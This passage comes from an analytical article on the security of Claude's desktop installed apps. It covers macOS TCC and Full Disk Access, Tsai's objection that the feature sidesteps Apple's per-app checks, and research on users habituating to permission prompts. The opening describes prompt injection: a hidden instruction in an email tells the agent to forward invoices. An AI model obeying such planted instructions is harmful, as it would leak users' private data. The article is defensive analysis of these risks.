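Anthropic requests new permission after every update, but this doesn't stop the attack, because it arrives in a new email and the app stays the same. Letting users turn off individual connector tools is more useful. If a meeting preparation page can read email but can't send any, a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices can't succeed through that connector. Keeping the page at the default level also protects the files on the disk. Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks, but an attacker can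 try many wordings and needs only one to work.

### Tsai's objection to the Mac permissions

Macs have a security barrier from Apple as well as Anthropic's permission levels. Tsai, who develops Mac software, objected on 1 December that installed apps weaken Apple's barrier.

#### How macOS decides what an app may read

The Mac's privacy system is called Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. Apple introduced it in its current form in 2018, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). It protects folders such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads, along with files on removable disks. The Eclectic Light Company describes what happened in macOS 26.4, the version current in April 2026, when an app tried to read one of these folders:

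1. macOS passed the request to a background service before it let the app see anything.
2. The service asked TCC whether this app had approval for this folder.
3. TCC looked in its database, checked details such as the app's digital signature, and told the service to allow or refuse the request.

If the user picked a file in an Open window, macOS treated that as consent. TCC also covered only reading, so an app could save a new file in Documents without TCC approval.

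TCC attributes each request to the app responsible for it. Command-line tools have no window for requesting permission, so TCC usually attributes their requests to Terminal, the program people run them in. If someone gives Terminal Full Disk Access, Apple's broadest permission for files, every tool they run there gets it too. The Eclectic Light Company therefore advises against leaving it on longer than necessary.

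Installed apps create much the same problem. Claude Code described Storage Lens to Viticci as "really a Claude process in disguise". The user has to give Full Disk Access to the Claude desktop app, which can pass it on to the installed apps. Tsai writes that this seems like an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that tends to cause trouble. The user can't set macOS to allow disk access for Storage Lens but deny it to an invoice tool that a colleague made.

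#### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

An app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export messages, emails, photos and even data from the Mac's other user accounts, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. The objection was stronger because on 16 November 2026, eight days before Anthropic's launch, Apple released a test version of macOS 27.3 that makes this permission harder to give.

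The suggested choice for most apps is now to select particular folders. To give an app full access, users have to click "Bypass System Protections" and confirm three consequences separately: the app will be able to read, change, delete and export all their data, view hidden and recently deleted photos, and browse websites as them. They then have to enter their password. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) adds that each confirmation has its own red button and that a warning sign stays next to the app in the settings.

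Apple had announced the plan in October, and the result pleased some people who had worried about it, including Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Tsai was less satisfied because apps still couldn't tell macOS which folders they needed. The third test version seems to address this. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that apps can now ask for specific sensitive folders through a feature called Private Folders.

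Tsai complains that Apple added all this friction for ordinary apps, only for Claude to make "an end run around the protections". Someone who goes through the red buttons once for a disk tool won't see them again for the next ten apps they install.

#### How serious the objection is

Giving Claude Full Disk Access doesn't automatically give every installed app access to the disk. Each app still needs Anthropic's own "full computer access" permission, so a timer at the default level stays as limited as before. A harmful app would have to get past Anthropic's check to reach the disk.

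The user loses a second, independent check. If the developer of an ordinary Mac program makes a mistake, Apple's system still applies. But macOS treats a request from an installed app as coming from Claude, which already has approval, so the protection depends entirely on Anthropic having written its own check correctly. Tsai is right about this, even if Anthropic's check turns out to be very good.

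Apple's new folder choices could restore part of what is lost. Giving Claude access to the Pictures folder instead of the whole disk would limit every installed app at once. The photo tool could still work, and no other app could read Documents through Claude. But all the apps would share the same limit, so adding Documents for one would open it to any other app with full computer access. The change also won't help people who have already given Claude Full Disk Access, because Apple leaves existing permissions in place. They would have to remove Claude from the list in Privacy & Security settings and add it again.

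macOS 27 has already closed one route for an attacker. Apple moved the database in which TCC keeps the user's decisions, so that a program with Full Disk Access can no longer rewrite them, according to Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. A harmful installed app that had reached the whole disk therefore shouldn't be able to approve itself for other things that TCC protects.

Tsai also suggests that "maybe" there is a bug that would let another program pretend to be one of Claude's small apps and get its access. He doesn't describe such a bug, and no one has demonstrated one. Anthropic seems to have considered impostors in at least one place, since the notification helper in Storage Lens runs only if a signed copy of Claude started it. But that check doesn't show how Claude identifies an app that asks for files.

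The objection applies only to the Mac. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can usually read the user's documents without asking, so Anthropic's permission would be the main barrier there anyway.

### Whether people read permission requests

Several of these protections work only if the user reads a request and thinks about it, and research on earlier systems suggests that many users don't. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before each installation, but only 17% of people in each group paid attention to it. Of those surveyed, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

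Anthropic's requests are better designed than those lists. They come one at a time, and a person who has just asked for a timer with an alarm can see why it needs to send notifications. The problem is how often the requests appear. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

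Someone who spends an evening improving a file organiser might approve full access ten times, always for a change they requested themselves. Each approval is reasonable, but the user learns to treat the request as a formality. A week later, a colleague edits the organiser and the same request appears. This request deserves more attention because someone else made the change, but the user is already in the habit of approving it.

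People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and fraudulent websites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, a problem that is often harmless. The design of a warning and people's experience with it both seem to affect whether they heed it.

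This suggests that Anthropic should ask for approval less often for the user's own small edits and give more detail about other people's. A request that named the colleague and summarised the change would be harder to approve without thinking. Apple is trying something similar in macOS 27.3. Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* that the new prompts show how many emails or messages an app could reach.
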